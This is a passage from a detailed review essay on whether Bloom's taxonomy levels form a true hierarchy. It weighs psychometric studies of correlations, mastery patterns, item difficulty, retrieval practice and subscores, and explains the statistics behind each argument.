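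Larsen and colleagues trace the 2001 swap of the top two levels to this project. The swap is reasonable, but the data that prompted it can't also serve as an independent test of it. Some of the misplacement at the top may also come from mislabeled items, since judges have particular trouble agreeing on which items belong to the higher-order levels.

### General ability and the forbidden links

Madaus, Woods and Nuttall (1973), in *A Causal Model Analysis of Bloom's Taxonomy*, tested for direct links that skip a level, which a strict hierarchy rules out. Using data from 1,128 students, they estimated how strongly each level predicted the levels above it, first with the six levels alone and then with general ability added to the model.

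In the first analysis they found eight forbidden links, but only one remained after they removed the influence of general ability. The levels were also arranged more like the letter Y than a line, with a single stem through the lower levels that split into two branches higher up. A student can reach the end of one branch without going along the other, so there is no single order for all six levels.

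Seven of the eight awkward links disappeared in the second analysis, but this doesn't necessarily support the hierarchy. Madaus and colleagues found that the links between neighboring levels, which are essential to the taxonomy, also depended heavily on general ability. If students who do well on Comprehension items also do well on Application items mainly because they are generally able, that correlation is poor evidence that application builds on comprehension.

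A single ability could produce most of this pattern without a hierarchy. Suppose every level measures the same general ability, with enough noise that each test correlates with that ability at 0.8. Any two tests then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, whether or not their levels are adjacent. For levels two steps apart, the product rule predicts 0.64 × 0.64 = 0.41, but the actual correlation is still 0.64. Forbidden links therefore appear throughout, and they vanish when we hold the general ability constant.

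There are two reasons not to treat this as a refutation, though. First, general ability can create a forbidden link even in a genuine hierarchy. If it contributes to all three ingredients but more to A than to B, a student's score on A gives extra information about C. Second, tests of general ability usually include a fair amount of comprehension and analysis, so holding general ability constant may remove some of what the levels are supposed to build on. Still, the result makes raw correlations much weaker evidence for the hierarchy, because a rival explanation fits them about as well.

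### Better statistics, same uncertainty

By the 1980s, researchers had structural equation models, which estimate the relations between underlying abilities instead of between noisy scores, so they can avoid the spurious links that unreliable tests create. *Testing the Simplex Assumption Underlying Bloom's Taxonomy* (Hill and McGaw, 1981) used this method to examine the hierarchy.

Larsen and colleagues found direct connections between levels that aren't neighbors, such as Comprehension and Analysis. They also found signs that Knowledge might belong to a different structure from the other five levels. If it does, there may still be some order from Comprehension upward, but Knowledge, or recall, isn't the lowest level in that order.

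This makes sense if every level draws on knowledge to a varying degree. A student needs facts to reword a sentence about tariffs and also to judge between two trade policies, but the facts are different, and the second task may well need more of them. The revisers partly accepted this when they gave types of knowledge their own dimension, but they kept Remember at the bottom of the other dimension, so people can still treat recall as the first step.

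*A General Approach for Testing for Correlated Errors in Longitudinal Data* (Gallini, 1983) reported a more favorable result. It also used structural equations, on data from gifted children in grades 6 to 8 who had taken a test of higher-order thinking. The expected structure mostly appeared, with analysis coming before synthesis and evaluation, as Bloom proposed. But the reported order covers only the top three of the six levels, so it does not show whether they build on recall. Correlations within a group as narrow as children selected for a gifted program can also be quite different from those in an ordinary classroom.

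Seddon reviewed the debate before either of these studies, in *The Properties of Bloom's Taxonomy of Educational Objectives for the Cognitive Domain* (1978). He concluded that nobody had shown whether the taxonomy had the properties its creators claimed, and he objected to the methods on both sides. His objections seem right, because noise can easily produce a forbidden link and a single ability can easily look like a simplex. Both those who found a hierarchy and those who found none often relied on patterns that several different structures could have produced.

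Sixteen years later, Kreitzer and Madaus (1994) reviewed the evidence again and reached much the same conclusion. Someone who uses the levels to sort items can tolerate this uncertainty, but someone who infers that a student has mastered Comprehension because the student passed Analysis is relying on a property that nobody had demonstrated in nearly forty years.

### Who masters what

Correlations describe how people differ from each other, but a strict hierarchy also implies that each person who has mastered a level has mastered every level below it. Three levels give eight possible combinations of mastery and non-mastery, and a strict hierarchy permits only four: none, the first level, the first two, or all three.

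Ravand and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring cognitive levels in high-stakes testing*, estimated how common each combination is. They used answers from 1,000 applicants to English PhD programs in Iran to 30 multiple-choice items on grammar, vocabulary and reading. Six experts each assigned the items to levels and found none that called for Apply, Evaluate or Create. The researchers then used a cognitive diagnostic model, a statistical method that estimates which skills each person has mastered from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In their final version, every item needed exactly one level, so the model didn't assume the hierarchy.

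| Mastered | Share of test-takers | Possible on a strict ladder? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 38.4% | Yes |
| Remember only | 12.2% | Yes |
| Remember and Understand | 7.2% | Yes |
| All three | 22.4% | Yes |
| Understand and Analyze | 13.7% | No |
| Understand only | 3.4% | No |
| Analyze only | 2.0% | No |
| Remember and Analyze | 0.7% | No |

Ravand and colleagues say these results support a hierarchy because few people mastered only Understand or only Analyze. But the last four rows add up to 20% of test-takers. The largest of those groups, people who mastered the top two levels without Remember, is a serious problem for a hierarchy because it is nearly twice the size of the group that mastered the bottom two without Analyze.

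Only about 7% of people who had mastered Analyze lacked Understand, which is close to what we would expect if Understand were a prerequisite, but about 37% of those who had mastered Understand lacked Remember. So in this exam, analysis may well have depended on understanding, but understanding didn't depend on whatever the Remember items measured. This fits the suggestion that Knowledge belongs to a different structure from the levels above it.

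I wouldn't lean on the exact numbers.

The overall mastery rates in the same paper are 56% for Remember, 39% for Understand and 28% for Analyze, but the combinations in the table add up to about 43%, 47% and 39%. The labels are also uncertain, because the researchers didn't calculate how well the six experts agreed, and they chose the labels that gave the best statistical fit. The levels may also partly reflect sections of the exam, since all seven Analyze items are among the last ten and six of the eight Remember items are in a row near the beginning. If those are, for example, a reading section and a vocabulary section, the 13.7% may simply be people who read well but missed some rare words.

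*Using Cognitive Diagnostic Modeling to Investigate Learning Taxonomy Assumptions* (Pattisapu Fox and Golden, 2020), a smaller study, tested the idea of a common foundation more directly. It analyzed two multiple-choice exams in social psychology, one with 33 questions and 86 students and the other with 58 questions and 47 students. It used key words to sort the questions into three skills: explaining, classifying or comparing, and inferring or interpreting.

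Pattisapu Fox and Golden then compared two models. In both, a student who has every skill a question requires answers correctly except for the occasional slip, and a student who lacks any of those skills can only guess. The first model assigned each question only its own skill. The second added one skill shared by all the questions, such as remembering, to represent the foundation that the taxonomy assumes. The first model was more likely for both exams, after a penalty for complexity. They conclude that this contradicts a basic assumption of the taxonomy.

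That conclusion is too strong. All three skills belong to the Understand level, so the study didn't compare Understand with Analyze or any other level. Key words are also a poor guide to what a question requires. The biggest problem is that this method can detect a shared skill only if a fair number of students lack it. Every question on the exam required students to read English, but a model with "reads English" as a shared skill would also do worse in the comparison. All the students could presumably read English, so the extra skill would complicate the model without improving its predictions of their answers. The same may be true of remembering, if most of the students had learned the basic terms. And 47 students are very few for estimating how common each combination of four skills is.

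### Does practicing facts help with harder questions?

If higher levels build on lower ones, strengthening the lower ones should improve the higher ones. Teachers and psychologists have argued about this for over a century, usually as a question of how to spend class time. *Examining the Relationship Between Fact Learning and Higher Order Learning* (Agarwal, 2011) uses James Greeno's names for the two camps. The "thinking with the basics" camp wants students to learn the basics so that they have something to think with, while the "thinking is basic" camp wants them to practice thinking from the beginning.

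The psychologist Daniel Willingham, whom Agarwal places in the first camp, argues that practice makes facts come to mind automatically, which frees working memory for the more complex parts of a task. But he doesn't expect isolated facts to do much good. Knowing that George Washington was the first president won't help anyone understand American government unless it connects to other knowledge, such as what presidents do.

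Agarwal ran three experiments on this question for her doctoral thesis and later published them as *Retrieval practice & Bloom's taxonomy* (Agarwal, 2019). In the first, 48 college students read eight passages of about 1,000 words, each giving both sides of a debate, such as whether welfare does more harm than good. They read two of the passages once, reread another two, took a fact quiz on two more, and took a higher-order quiz on the last two. The fact quizzes covered the main ideas stated in the text, and the higher-order quizzes had questions at the Apply, Analyze, Evaluate and Create levels. All the questions were multiple choice, and students saw the correct answer after each one. Two days later they took either a fact test or a higher-order test on each passage.

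The second experiment, with another 48 students, compared different combinations of quizzes. These are the average scores on the later tests:

| Experiment | After the first reading | Fact test | Higher-order test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Nothing more | 54% | 44% |
| 1 | Reread the passage | 54% | 49% |
| 1 | One fact quiz | 78% | 46% |
| 1 | One higher-order quiz | 53% | 72% |
| 2 | Two fact quizzes | 90% | 48% |
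| 2 | One higher-order quiz | 54% | 77% |
| 2 | Two higher-order quizzes | 53% | 85% |
| 2 | One quiz of each kind | 78% | 71% |

Fact quizzes greatly improved scores on the fact test but had no detectable effect on higher-order questions. Even students who had taken two fact quizzes, and scored 90% on the fact test, got only 48% on the higher-order test. There was no sign of Willingham's mechanism either. Students rated their mental effort from 1 to 9 after each question. On higher-order questions they answered correctly, their average rating was 4.97 after a fact quiz, 5.18 after reading once and 4.80 after reading twice. These differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

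Conversely, students who had taken higher-order quizzes did no better on the fact test than students who had only read the passage. This result is just as hard to reconcile with a cumulative hierarchy. If answering a higher-order question uses all the abilities below it, practicing such questions should also exercise recall.

However, the later tests reused the quiz questions in different words, with the answer choices in a new order, and students had already seen the correct answers. A student who got a higher-order question right the second time might have been evaluating an argument, or might just have remembered the answer. By Bloom's reasoning, a familiar problem can turn into a recall item. So the jump to 72% is weak evidence that students got better at higher-order thinking.

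The failure of the fact quizzes is harder to explain away in this way, but the quizzes may not have covered the facts that the higher-order questions required. One fact question asked for the main reason an author opposed welfare programs (they benefit neither recipients nor taxpayers), and one higher-order question asked what kind of society the same author would expect without the programs (one where people are self-reliant). It isn't obvious that knowing the first answer would lead a student to the second. A better test would identify the facts each higher-order question requires and drill exactly those.

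The third experiment used results from 122 students in a sixth-grade social studies class. Quizzes that mixed fact and higher-order questions led to the best results on higher-order questions, though only marginally better than higher-order quizzes alone. This gives some support to the view that facts help. But no group took only fact quizzes, so the conclusion that fact quizzes don't improve higher-order performance is based on the college students' results.

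*Testing Effect on High-Level Cognitive Skills* describes a classroom experiment that avoids the repeated questions. Students in an introductory biology course took unit exams written entirely at the Apply level or above. Their final exam had new items, some on content the unit exams had tested and some on content covered only in class. Students did better on higher-order items when a unit exam had tested the content, but showed no such benefit on items that asked for basic recall or comprehension. The researchers think students had become better at applying particular skills to particular content.

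This agrees with Agarwal's finding that higher-order practice does little for the basics. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers had to rely on expert opinion to make the two sets of content equally difficult, and there were only 28 higher-order items. Still, both studies suggest that people get better at the kind of question they practice, on the material they practice it with, which is more specific than a ladder of general abilities would imply.

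### Needing knowledge and needing the level below

Students still need some knowledge before they can think about a subject. Agarwal quotes Robert Sternberg and two colleagues, who wrote that "one cannot analyze what one knows if one knows nothing." Her experiments with college students don't contradict this, because those students had all read the passages before taking any quiz. The fact quizzes added to knowledge they already had. The experiments didn't test students who had never seen the passages, and those students would presumably have done badly.

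An ability can be essential and still have no visible effect in the data. If every student in a class knows what a tariff is, knowing it won't correlate with anything, and more practice won't raise anyone's score. The same knowledge would matter a great deal in a class where half the students had never heard of tariffs. This is one reason a failed simplex doesn't show that knowledge is unnecessary.

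The evidence supports the claim that a task needs some knowledge, but not the much stronger claim that each level is a prerequisite for the next. Some neighboring levels seem to be related in roughly the expected way, such as Understand and Analyze in the Iranian exam, and the lower four levels in Kropp and Stoker's tests. The evidence for the full hierarchy is much weaker. The lowest level may not belong in it, the upper levels may branch rather than form a single sequence, and general ability may explain much of the relationship between levels.

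If a student spots what the editorial about steel tariffs takes for granted, we can infer that the student knew enough about tariffs to follow the argument, but not that the student would do well on a recall test about trade law or could work out what a bicycle tariff does to prices. If the student then fails the recall test, that isn't a good reason to dismiss the analysis as a fluke.

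## Are higher-level tasks harder for people?

Test writers who want a harder question often pick a higher level of the taxonomy, and people who see scores fall from one level to the next often take the drop as a sign that the levels form a hierarchy. Both habits assume that more complex items are more difficult.

Higher-level tasks can be easier for people than lower-level ones. Few people remember the year of the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act, but most can work out what a tariff on imported bicycles does to the price of bicycles made at home. An item's difficulty also depends on who is answering. In many countries, most people couldn't name the capital of Burkina Faso, but nearly everyone in Burkina Faso knows it is Ouagadougou.

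In *Complexity and Difficulty of Items in Learning Systems*, Pelánek, Effenberger and Čechák distinguish complexity, which is a property of the item itself, from difficulty, which describes how students perform on it. They suggest measuring complexity using only the item's description and difficulty using only students' answers. They also call taxonomies coarse measures of complexity, because a taxonomy gives two linear equations the same label even if one is much harder to solve. Much of the variation in difficulty can therefore be among items at the same level, and the taxonomy can't explain that variation.

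Louis Guttman, the psychometrician who introduced the simplex, pointed out that difficulty and complexity need not be correlated. A simplex depends only on correlations, which don't change when one test gets easier by the same amount for everybody. Crawford (1968), in *Item Difficulty as Related to the Complexity of Intellectual Processes*, compared the order of difficulty with the order of complexity in eight medical examinations and found that they differed in all but one. This shows that one is a poor substitute for the other, but not that they were unrelated, since a single swap is enough to make two orders differ. *Theoretical Complexity vs. Rasch Item Difficulty in Reading Tests* similarly observes that the more difficult items in reading tests often represent lower-order abilities.

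### Difficulty in real exams

The best evidence that higher-level items are harder comes from a veterinary school. Rush, Rankin and White (2016), in *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty*, analyzed 1,925 items that 50 faculty members had written for a class of 112 third-year students. Two of the researchers independently rated every item on a five-level version of Bloom's taxonomy and settled disagreements by discussion. The first two levels covered recall of facts and concepts, the third covered simple cases, and the fourth covered complex cases and test results. Scores fell as the level rose from the first to the fourth, and only two items reached the fifth. The analysis accounted for course and instructor, so a few demanding teachers probably don't explain the pattern. But the raters may have tended to call an item complex because it looked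 hard.

The relation between cognitive level and difficulty nearly disappears in introductory science courses. Momsen and colleagues (2013), in *Using Assessments to Investigate and Compare the Nature of Learning*, had three raters for each subject classify exam items from one American university by cognitive level. The raters agreed on 83% of the biology items and 76% of the physics items before discussing them. Across 902 multiple-choice biology items, the correlation between an item's level and the share of students who got it right was −0.02, effectively zero. Across 278 physics items it was −0.17, so higher-level items were slightly harder, but level accounted for only about 3% of the variation in difficulty rank.

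Those courses had few higher-level items, though. Momsen and colleagues classified 93% of the biology items as Knowledge or Comprehension, and 92% of the physics items as Comprehension or Application. The study is decent evidence that neighboring levels near the bottom differ little in difficulty, but weak evidence about the higher levels.

In *Relationships between Bloom's taxonomy, judges' estimation of item difficulty and psychometric properties*, Hamamoto, Silva and colleagues (2020) studied a test with a much wider spread. It had 119 usable items, answered by 771 final-year students at ten Brazilian medical schools. On average, students got 29% of the low-level items wrong, 34% of the medium-level ones and 36% of the high-level ones. The correlation between level and difficulty was 0.17, which the researchers reported as no correlation because it narrowly missed statistical significance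 (p = 0.06). But the correlation in the physics courses was the same size, and was significant because it came from more than twice as many items. The most reasonable estimate in both cases is a weak relation.

The labels in these studies aren't equivalent either. Two experts placed 44% of the Brazilian items in the top group, which was meant for synthesis and evaluation. The veterinary raters found only two items in 1,925 that called for evaluation. The exams are unlikely to have differed that much, so "high-level" probably means something different in each study.

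The Brazilian study also asked a panel of experts to predict whether each item would be easy, medium or difficult. Students got 28% of the items rated easy wrong, 37% of those rated medium and 49% of those rated difficult. The panel put only 54% of the items in the right category, but the error rates for its easy and difficult items differed by 21 percentage points, three times the gap between low-level and high-level items. If a test maker wants harder items, asking judges about difficulty seems to work better than asking them about levels.

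The conditions of an exam may also affect the gap between levels. Davies, McLean and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of factual recall and higher-order cognitive domains*, compared two second-year exams at a London medical school. In 2019, students took the exam without any resources, and in 2020 they took a different version at home with free use of the internet. Each exam had 128 multiple-choice items:

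| Exam | Remember | Understand and Apply | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed-book, 2019 | 73.0% | 70.4% | 2.6 points |
| Open-book, 2020 | 88.7% | 84.4% | 4.3 points |

Davies and colleagues had predicted a wider gap in the open-book exam, because students can look up a fact more easily than the answer to a new problem. They found both the gap and its growth highly significant. However, they counted every student's answer as a separate trial, so their result shows that these particular sets of items differed, but not that Remember items are easier in general. Scores varied so much between items at the same level that another set of items could easily have produced no gap. If we treat the items as a sample of those the school might have used, the closed-book gap of 2.6 points has a standard error of about 3.3 points, and the 1.7-point growth has a standard error of about 4 points.

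Higher-level items are sometimes easier for people than recall items. *Associations between item characteristics and statistical performance* (Bosi, O'Mara and colleagues, 2023) examined 173 items from five years of pediatric exams in Sydney, each taken by nearly 300 medical students. Recall items were harder than the others, with a correlation of −0.18 between being a recall item and the share of correct answers. Application items were slightly easier, although this was statistically significant only when repeated uses of an item were counted separately.

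*Measuring cognitive levels in high-stakes testing*, the study of 1,000 applicants to English PhD programs in Iran, found the strongest relation between level and difficulty but used the fewest items. Level accounted for 45% of the variation in difficulty across its 30 items. Remember items were the easiest, but the regression has the same coefficient for Understand and Analyze, so it is no evidence that analysis was harder than understanding. Ravand and colleagues suggest that people who lacked comprehension failed the Analyze items whatever their analytical ability, which would hide the contribution of analysis. A more basic problem is that they chose their labels for statistical fit, which favors labels that predict difficulty.

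### Separating strong students from weak ones

Exam analysts also check whether an item separates strong students from weak ones. Rush and colleagues used a common measure of this, the discrimination index. Students are ranked by their total exam score, and the index is the share of the top 27% who got the item right minus the share of the bottom 27% who did. If 90% of the top group and 60% of the bottom group get an item right, its index is 0.30.

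In the veterinary exams, both difficulty and the discrimination index rose with level. These two results aren't independent, because a very easy item can't discriminate much. If 95% of a class gets an item right, the index is highest when all the errors fall in the bottom group, which is 27% of the class. Then 5 of every 27 students in that group get it wrong, and the index is 0.19. At 80% correct, the limit is 0.74. So the rise in difficulty may explain some of the rise in discrimination.

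The Brazilian results are more informative because average difficulty hardly changed between levels. The discrimination index was 0.28 for low-level items, 0.31 for medium-level and 0.35 for high-level, and its correlation with level was 0.25. In the Sydney exams, however, level had no significant relation to discrimination. Hamamoto and colleagues also mention a 2011 study by Kibble and Johnson in which level predicted neither difficulty nor discrimination.

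| Study | Items | Harder at higher levels? | Better at separating students? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rush and colleagues | 1,925, veterinary medicine | Yes | Yes |
| Momsen and colleagues | 902, biology | No | Not studied |
| Momsen and colleagues | 278, physics | Slightly | Not studied |
| Davies and colleagues | 256, basic medical science | Slightly | Not studied |
| Bosi and colleagues | 173, pediatrics | No, recall was harder | No |
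| Hamamoto and colleagues | 119, general medicine | Perhaps slightly | Yes |
| Ravand and colleagues | 30, English | Yes | Not studied |

A complex item might discriminate better because it draws on more of what a student knows. That would fit either a hierarchy or a single general ability equally well. The discrimination index measures how closely scores on an item agree with scores on the rest of the exam, so a high value can't show that the item captures an ability the other items miss.

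### Why the results disagree

One possible reason is that badly written items are easy regardless of their level. Multiple-choice items need distractors, wrong answers meant to tempt students who don't know the right one. In the veterinary exams, students got 95% of items right when at least one distractor was implausible and 80% when all were plausible. This 15-point difference is much larger than most of the differences between levels. The average discrimination index was 0.09 for items with an implausible distractor and 0.20 for items without one.

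If 30% of recall items and 10% of application items had implausible distractors, and such distractors made an item 15 points easier, recall items would be 3 points easier on average (0.2 × 15) even if level itself made no difference. That is about the size of the gap in the closed-book exam in London. Rush and colleagues note that recall items are more prone to writing flaws, so this is a realistic worry. Flaws don't explain away their own result, though, because level still predicted difficulty after they accounted for them.

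Response format also affects scores. The veterinary exams included 236 true/false items, on which students averaged about 94%, compared with about 82% on the multiple-choice items. The researchers didn't include this difference in their list of variables. If all the true/false items were recall items, they would have raised the average for the two recall levels by about 2 points. Guessing also shrinks the gaps between levels. If 80% of students know the answer to one item, 60% know the answer to another, and the rest guess, the scores with four options will be 85% and 70%, a gap of 15 points instead of 20. With true/false items, the scores will be 90% and 80%, a gap of 10 points.

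Differences between topics probably matter more than either of these. Kumar, Suneja and Swee (2021), in *Development and Test-Item Analysis of a Freely Available 1900-Item Question Bank*, gave 1,900 rheumatology items to 32 doctors, most of them in specialist training. The average score on a topic ranged from 33% for Whipple disease, a rare infection, to 81% for disorders of the peripheral nerves. They found no major differences in difficulty between the six Bloom levels. However, the figures for individual items are rough because only 32 people took the test, and the spread of almost 50 points between topics could hide a modest effect of level.

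Topic and level also tend to overlap, as in the Brazilian test. Of its 35 low-level items, 17 came from public health, the easiest of the six subjects. An overall comparison between levels can't show whether the low-level items were easier because they tested recall or because students found public health easy.

Students also get better at what they practice. Bosi and colleagues found that questions about diagnosis were easier than the rest, and they suggest that students at this stage practice diagnosis more than treatment. If a course spends months on diagnosing children and a few minutes on how common each disease is, the recall questions may well be harder. In physics, according to Momsen and colleagues, conceptual questions often count only as Comprehension but are notoriously difficult because students fall back on intuition or take shortcuts in their reasoning.

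Another explanation is that exam writers adjust difficulty on purpose. An examiner who wants an average of about 80% may choose obscure facts for the recall items and routine cases for the application items, then drop any that prove too hard. The Sydney examiners reviewed any item that fewer than 20% of students got right. Of the seven questions they discarded before the analysis, three asked students to recall an epidemiological statistic. Choices like these could make the levels look equally hard in an exam even if higher-level tasks are harder in ordinary work. The average score on recall items also depends heavily on which facts the examiners chose.

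### What a drop in scores can and can't show

A drop in scores from one level to the next shows that the higher-level items on that exam were harder for the people who took it, under the conditions in which they took it. A teacher can use that to decide what to review. But to conclude that the level caused the drop, we would need items at each level that match in topic, format and quality, and most exams don't have them.

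Even a drop in scores between perfectly matched items wouldn't establish a hierarchy. Suppose 85% of students pass a recall item and 60% pass an application item that is supposed to build on it. In a strict hierarchy, no students would pass the application item but fail the recall item. If the two results were independent, 9% of all students would do so. The same averages are even possible if 15% do, which is a quarter of those who pass the application item. AI benchmarks often report only the average score for each level, which is the same in all three cases.

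If scores don't drop, that doesn't refute the hierarchy either, because the recall items may ask for facts that the higher-level items don't need. The hierarchy would be in trouble if many students could diagnose an illness but couldn't recall the signs the diagnosis depends on. To look for such students, researchers would have to pair each higher-level item with recall items on exactly the facts it requires, then compare each student's answers, allowing for lucky guesses and slips.

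## Do the levels measure different abilities in people?

A separate score for each level is useful in a profile of strengths only if students rank differently from one level to another. Average scores can't show whether they do, so researchers look at which students get which items right, usually by comparing statistical models.

The simplest model is unidimensional. It gives each student a single ability, and the chance of getting any item right rises with that ability. Items can still differ in difficulty and in how sharply they separate strong students from weak ones. A multidimensional model gives each student a separate ability for each level, so answers to Analyze items, for example, depend only on the student's Analyze ability. It also estimates the latent correlations between these abilities.

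Researchers then compare how well the models fit the answers. A model with more abilities can nearly always fit at least slightly better, so most comparisons penalize complexity. But with tens of thousands of students, even a trivial improvement can outweigh the penalty. Better fit is evidence that the levels aren't perfectly interchangeable, but the latent correlation shows how much they differ, so it matters more when deciding whether to report a score for each level.

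### Why a correlation of 0.95 leaves little to report

Suppose a test has equal numbers of lower-order and higher-order items, each half has a reliability of 0.80, and the latent correlation between the two abilities is 0.95. If each ability has a variance of 1, a reliability of 0.80 means that each score also contains noise with a variance of 0.25, since 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.80. Now take the gap between a student's two scores:

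- Variance of the real gap between the abilities: 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.95 = 0.10
- Variance of the noise in the gap: 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50
- Share of the variation in gaps that is real: 0.10 ÷ 0.60 = 17%

So when a student seems weaker at analysis than at recall, compared with classmates, the teacher is mostly looking at luck.

Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed guidelines for deciding whether a subscore, a score on part of a test, is worth reporting. The central idea, as Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011) explain in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, is that a subscore should estimate the ability it is named after better than the total score does. In the example, the higher-order score accounts for 80% of the variation in higher-order ability, which is just its reliability. The total score accounts for more:

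(1 + 0.95)² ÷ (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.95 + 0.50) = 3.80 ÷ 4.40 = 86%

The top of the fraction is the squared covariance between the total score and higher-order ability, and the bottom is the variance of the total score. The total does better because it has twice as many items, and the extra ones measure nearly the same thing. At lower correlations the advantage disappears:

| Latent correlation | Share of the gap between scores that is real | Higher-order ability explained by the higher-order score | Higher-order ability explained by the total score |
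| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 62% | 80% | 69% |
| 0.80 | 44% | 80% | 79% |
| 0.90 | 29% | 80% | 84% |
| 0.95 | 17% | 80% | 86% |

A longer test can make a subscore useful, but at a correlation of 0.95, each half would need a reliability of about 0.95. Raising reliability to that level from 0.80 would take nearly five times as many items. *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value* (Feinberg and Wainer, 2014) gives a shortcut, derived from simulations, that leads to the same reliability threshold.

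Real tests often fail this check. Sinharay and colleagues describe a survey of 25 operational tests, 16 of which had no subscore that added anything to the total score. The other nine averaged at least 24 items per subscore, but only some of their subscores were worth reporting. Simulations suggested, as a rule of thumb, that a subscore needs roughly 20 items and a latent correlation with the other subscores below about 0.85.

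Subscores based on few items can mislead even when the subjects are as different as mathematics and science. Sinharay and colleagues split an exam for prospective teachers into three short forms, each with 10 items per subject. On one form, 373 people looked weak in mathematics and strong in science. Only 49% of them did better in science than in mathematics on another form, so the pattern on the first form was largely noise and a poor reason to give them all extra mathematics lessons.

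### Massachusetts English tests, 2001 to 2023

The largest recent attempt to separate higher-order from lower-order thinking is *The Challenge of Capturing Higher-Order Thinking Skills at Scale* (Wang and Schueler, 2026). It used existing state English tests from Massachusetts for grades 3 to 8 and grade 10, with about 70,000 students per grade each year. Wang and Schueler used Webb's Depth of Knowledge to label all 3,570 items whose text the state had published, and counted levels 3 and 4 (strategic and extended thinking) as higher-order. Identifying a part of speech was level 1, summarizing was level 2, and explaining why an author used a literary device was level 3.

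The labels seem reliable by the standards of this field. A research assistant trained with one of the researchers until they agreed on 90% of 267 items, then labeled the rest, and the researcher independently labeled a random third of those. They agreed on the exact level for 90.6% of items and on higher-order versus lower-order for 95.5%. About 19% of the items were higher-order, so if both coders used that label equally often, 95.5% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.85. Mislabeling is therefore unlikely to have hidden a large difference between the two tiers, although a different team might divide the items differently.

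Wang and Schueler fitted three models to each of 133 test versions. The first had a single ability in English, the second had separate but correlated higher-order and lower-order abilities, and the third had a general ability in English plus whatever else the items in each tier had in common.

The single-ability model met the usual standards of good fit for all 133 versions. The two-ability model gave usable estimates for 100 of them, and the results depended heavily on when students took the test. Massachusetts replaced its older tests with ones aligned to the Common Core, a set of school standards shared by many American states:

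| | Older tests, 2001–2014 | Newer tests, 2017–2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher-order share of items | 17% | 28% |
| Higher-order share of points | 35% | 53% |
| Average latent correlation between tiers | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Range of latent correlations | 0.66 to 0.99 | 0.925 to 1.00 |

On the newer tests, the two tiers measure practically the same thing. The third model's results support this, though it gave usable estimates for only two versions of those tests. In both, the tiers explained almost nothing beyond general ability in English.

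On the older tests, at least three quarters of the usable correlations in most grades were below 0.90, and 17% overall were below 0.80. The exception was third grade, where the average correlation was 0.91. The two-ability model usually fit slightly better than the single-ability model, but both fit so well that Wang and Schueler consider them practically indistinguishable. They conclude that researchers could use some of these grades and years to study higher-order thinking separately, but should check each test first. They advise against the approach in most settings.

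The older tests may not have separated kinds of thinking, though. Across the tests, 47% of the higher-order items asked for a written response, while none of the lower-order items did. A student who reads well but writes poorly would look weak at higher-order thinking. Wang and Schueler suggest that researchers who use these labels repeat their analyses with only the multiple-choice higher-order items, which would be a good test of whether writing skill explains the results.

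Response format probably doesn't fully explain the change, because higher-order items were also worth far more than their share of the points on the newer tests, which suggests that many of them required writing too. Another possible reason is that level 1 items, the easiest kind of lower-order item, fell from 21% of the total in 2001 to 5% in 2023, so the later comparison was mostly between adjacent levels, 2 and 3. The older tests also had only about seven higher-order items each (17% of roughly 40), far fewer than the 20 that Sinharay and colleagues recommend, so an individual student's higher-order score would be unreliable even where the correlation was low.

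Wang and Schueler also checked whether the scores predict later education. They had no records of what happened to individual students, so they used the graduation and college entry rates of each tenth grader's school. Among students with the same lower-order score, those whose higher-order score was one standard deviation higher attended schools with college entry rates 1.26 percentage points higher on average. The corresponding difference for the lower-order score was 5.36 points. The higher-order score had no statistically significant relation to high school graduation rates once they accounted for the lower-order score.

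They take the college result as a sign that the higher-order score measures something extra, but two noisy measures of a single ability can also each improve a prediction. If both scores measured only one ability, their relative contributions should be the same for every outcome. The weaker result for graduation hints that the contributions vary, but finding a significant result for one outcome and not for another is poor evidence that the two results differ.

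To study the order in which skills develop, Wang and Schueler compared tenth graders' scores on higher-order and lower-order items that tested the same standard, such as identifying a theme. Students earned nearly all the higher-order points but almost none of the lower-order points in only 2.2% of cases, while they earned full marks on both in 31.8%. Wang and Schueler see this as support for lower-order skills developing first. But the first combination would also be rare if both kinds of item measured a single ability, especially if the higher-order items were somewhat harder, as they were here.

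They also suggest that the newer tests may capture higher-order thinking as a whole, since about 30% of the items call for it and all the items measure the same ability. A latent correlation near 1 doesn't establish this, because it fits equally well if the supposedly higher-order items mostly measure ordinary reading. Researchers would need evidence from outside the test to decide what to call the single ability.

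### Topics separate students more than kinds of thinking do

A German study, *Separating cognitive and content domains in mathematical competence* (Harks, Klieme and colleagues, 2014), examined the levels more fairly by using items designed for the purpose. It tested 1,570 ninth graders with 122 items on two topics, linear equations and the Pythagorean theorem. Within each topic, some items tested technical competence, such as calculating the missing side of a right triangle. Others tested modeling competence, which means translating a real problem into mathematics or interpreting the answer. In one modeling item, a driver is considering a shortcut through a residential area, and students tick the information needed to decide, without solving the problem.

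These two kinds of thinking resemble carrying out a procedure and working out which procedure the situation needs, though they aren't Bloom's levels. Harks and colleagues tried to measure them separately. Most modeling items required no calculation, and where one did, the graders ignored technical mistakes.

They compared models using AIC, a measure of fit that penalizes complexity. A lower AIC is better, so the table shows how far each model reduced it compared with a single mathematical ability. As a benchmark, they also ran a model with four groups of items chosen arbitrarily:

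| Abilities in the model | Reduction in AIC | Latent correlations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four arbitrary groups | −12 (worse) | 0.90 to 1.00 |
| Technical and modeling | 68 | 0.82 |
| Linear equations and Pythagorean theorem | 135 | 0.62 |
| Each kind of thinking within each topic | 218 | 0.48 to 0.85 |

The arbitrary groups show that the method doesn't find separate abilities in every grouping. It does separate technical from modeling competence, but it separates the two topics much more clearly. Harks and colleagues say that a correlation of 0.82 could justify either one total score or two separate ones. That matches the arithmetic above, where a subscore with a reliability of 0.80 and a latent correlation of about 0.8 does roughly as well as the total.

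The model with four abilities weakens the case for describing a student as "good at applying procedures" in general. Technical competence (carrying out procedures) in linear equations correlated more strongly with modeling competence in the same topic (0.62) than with technical competence in the Pythagorean theorem (0.54). This may depend on the skill. Harks and colleagues cite an earlier study that found correlations of 0.90 to 0.97 between reasoning in four areas of mathematics.

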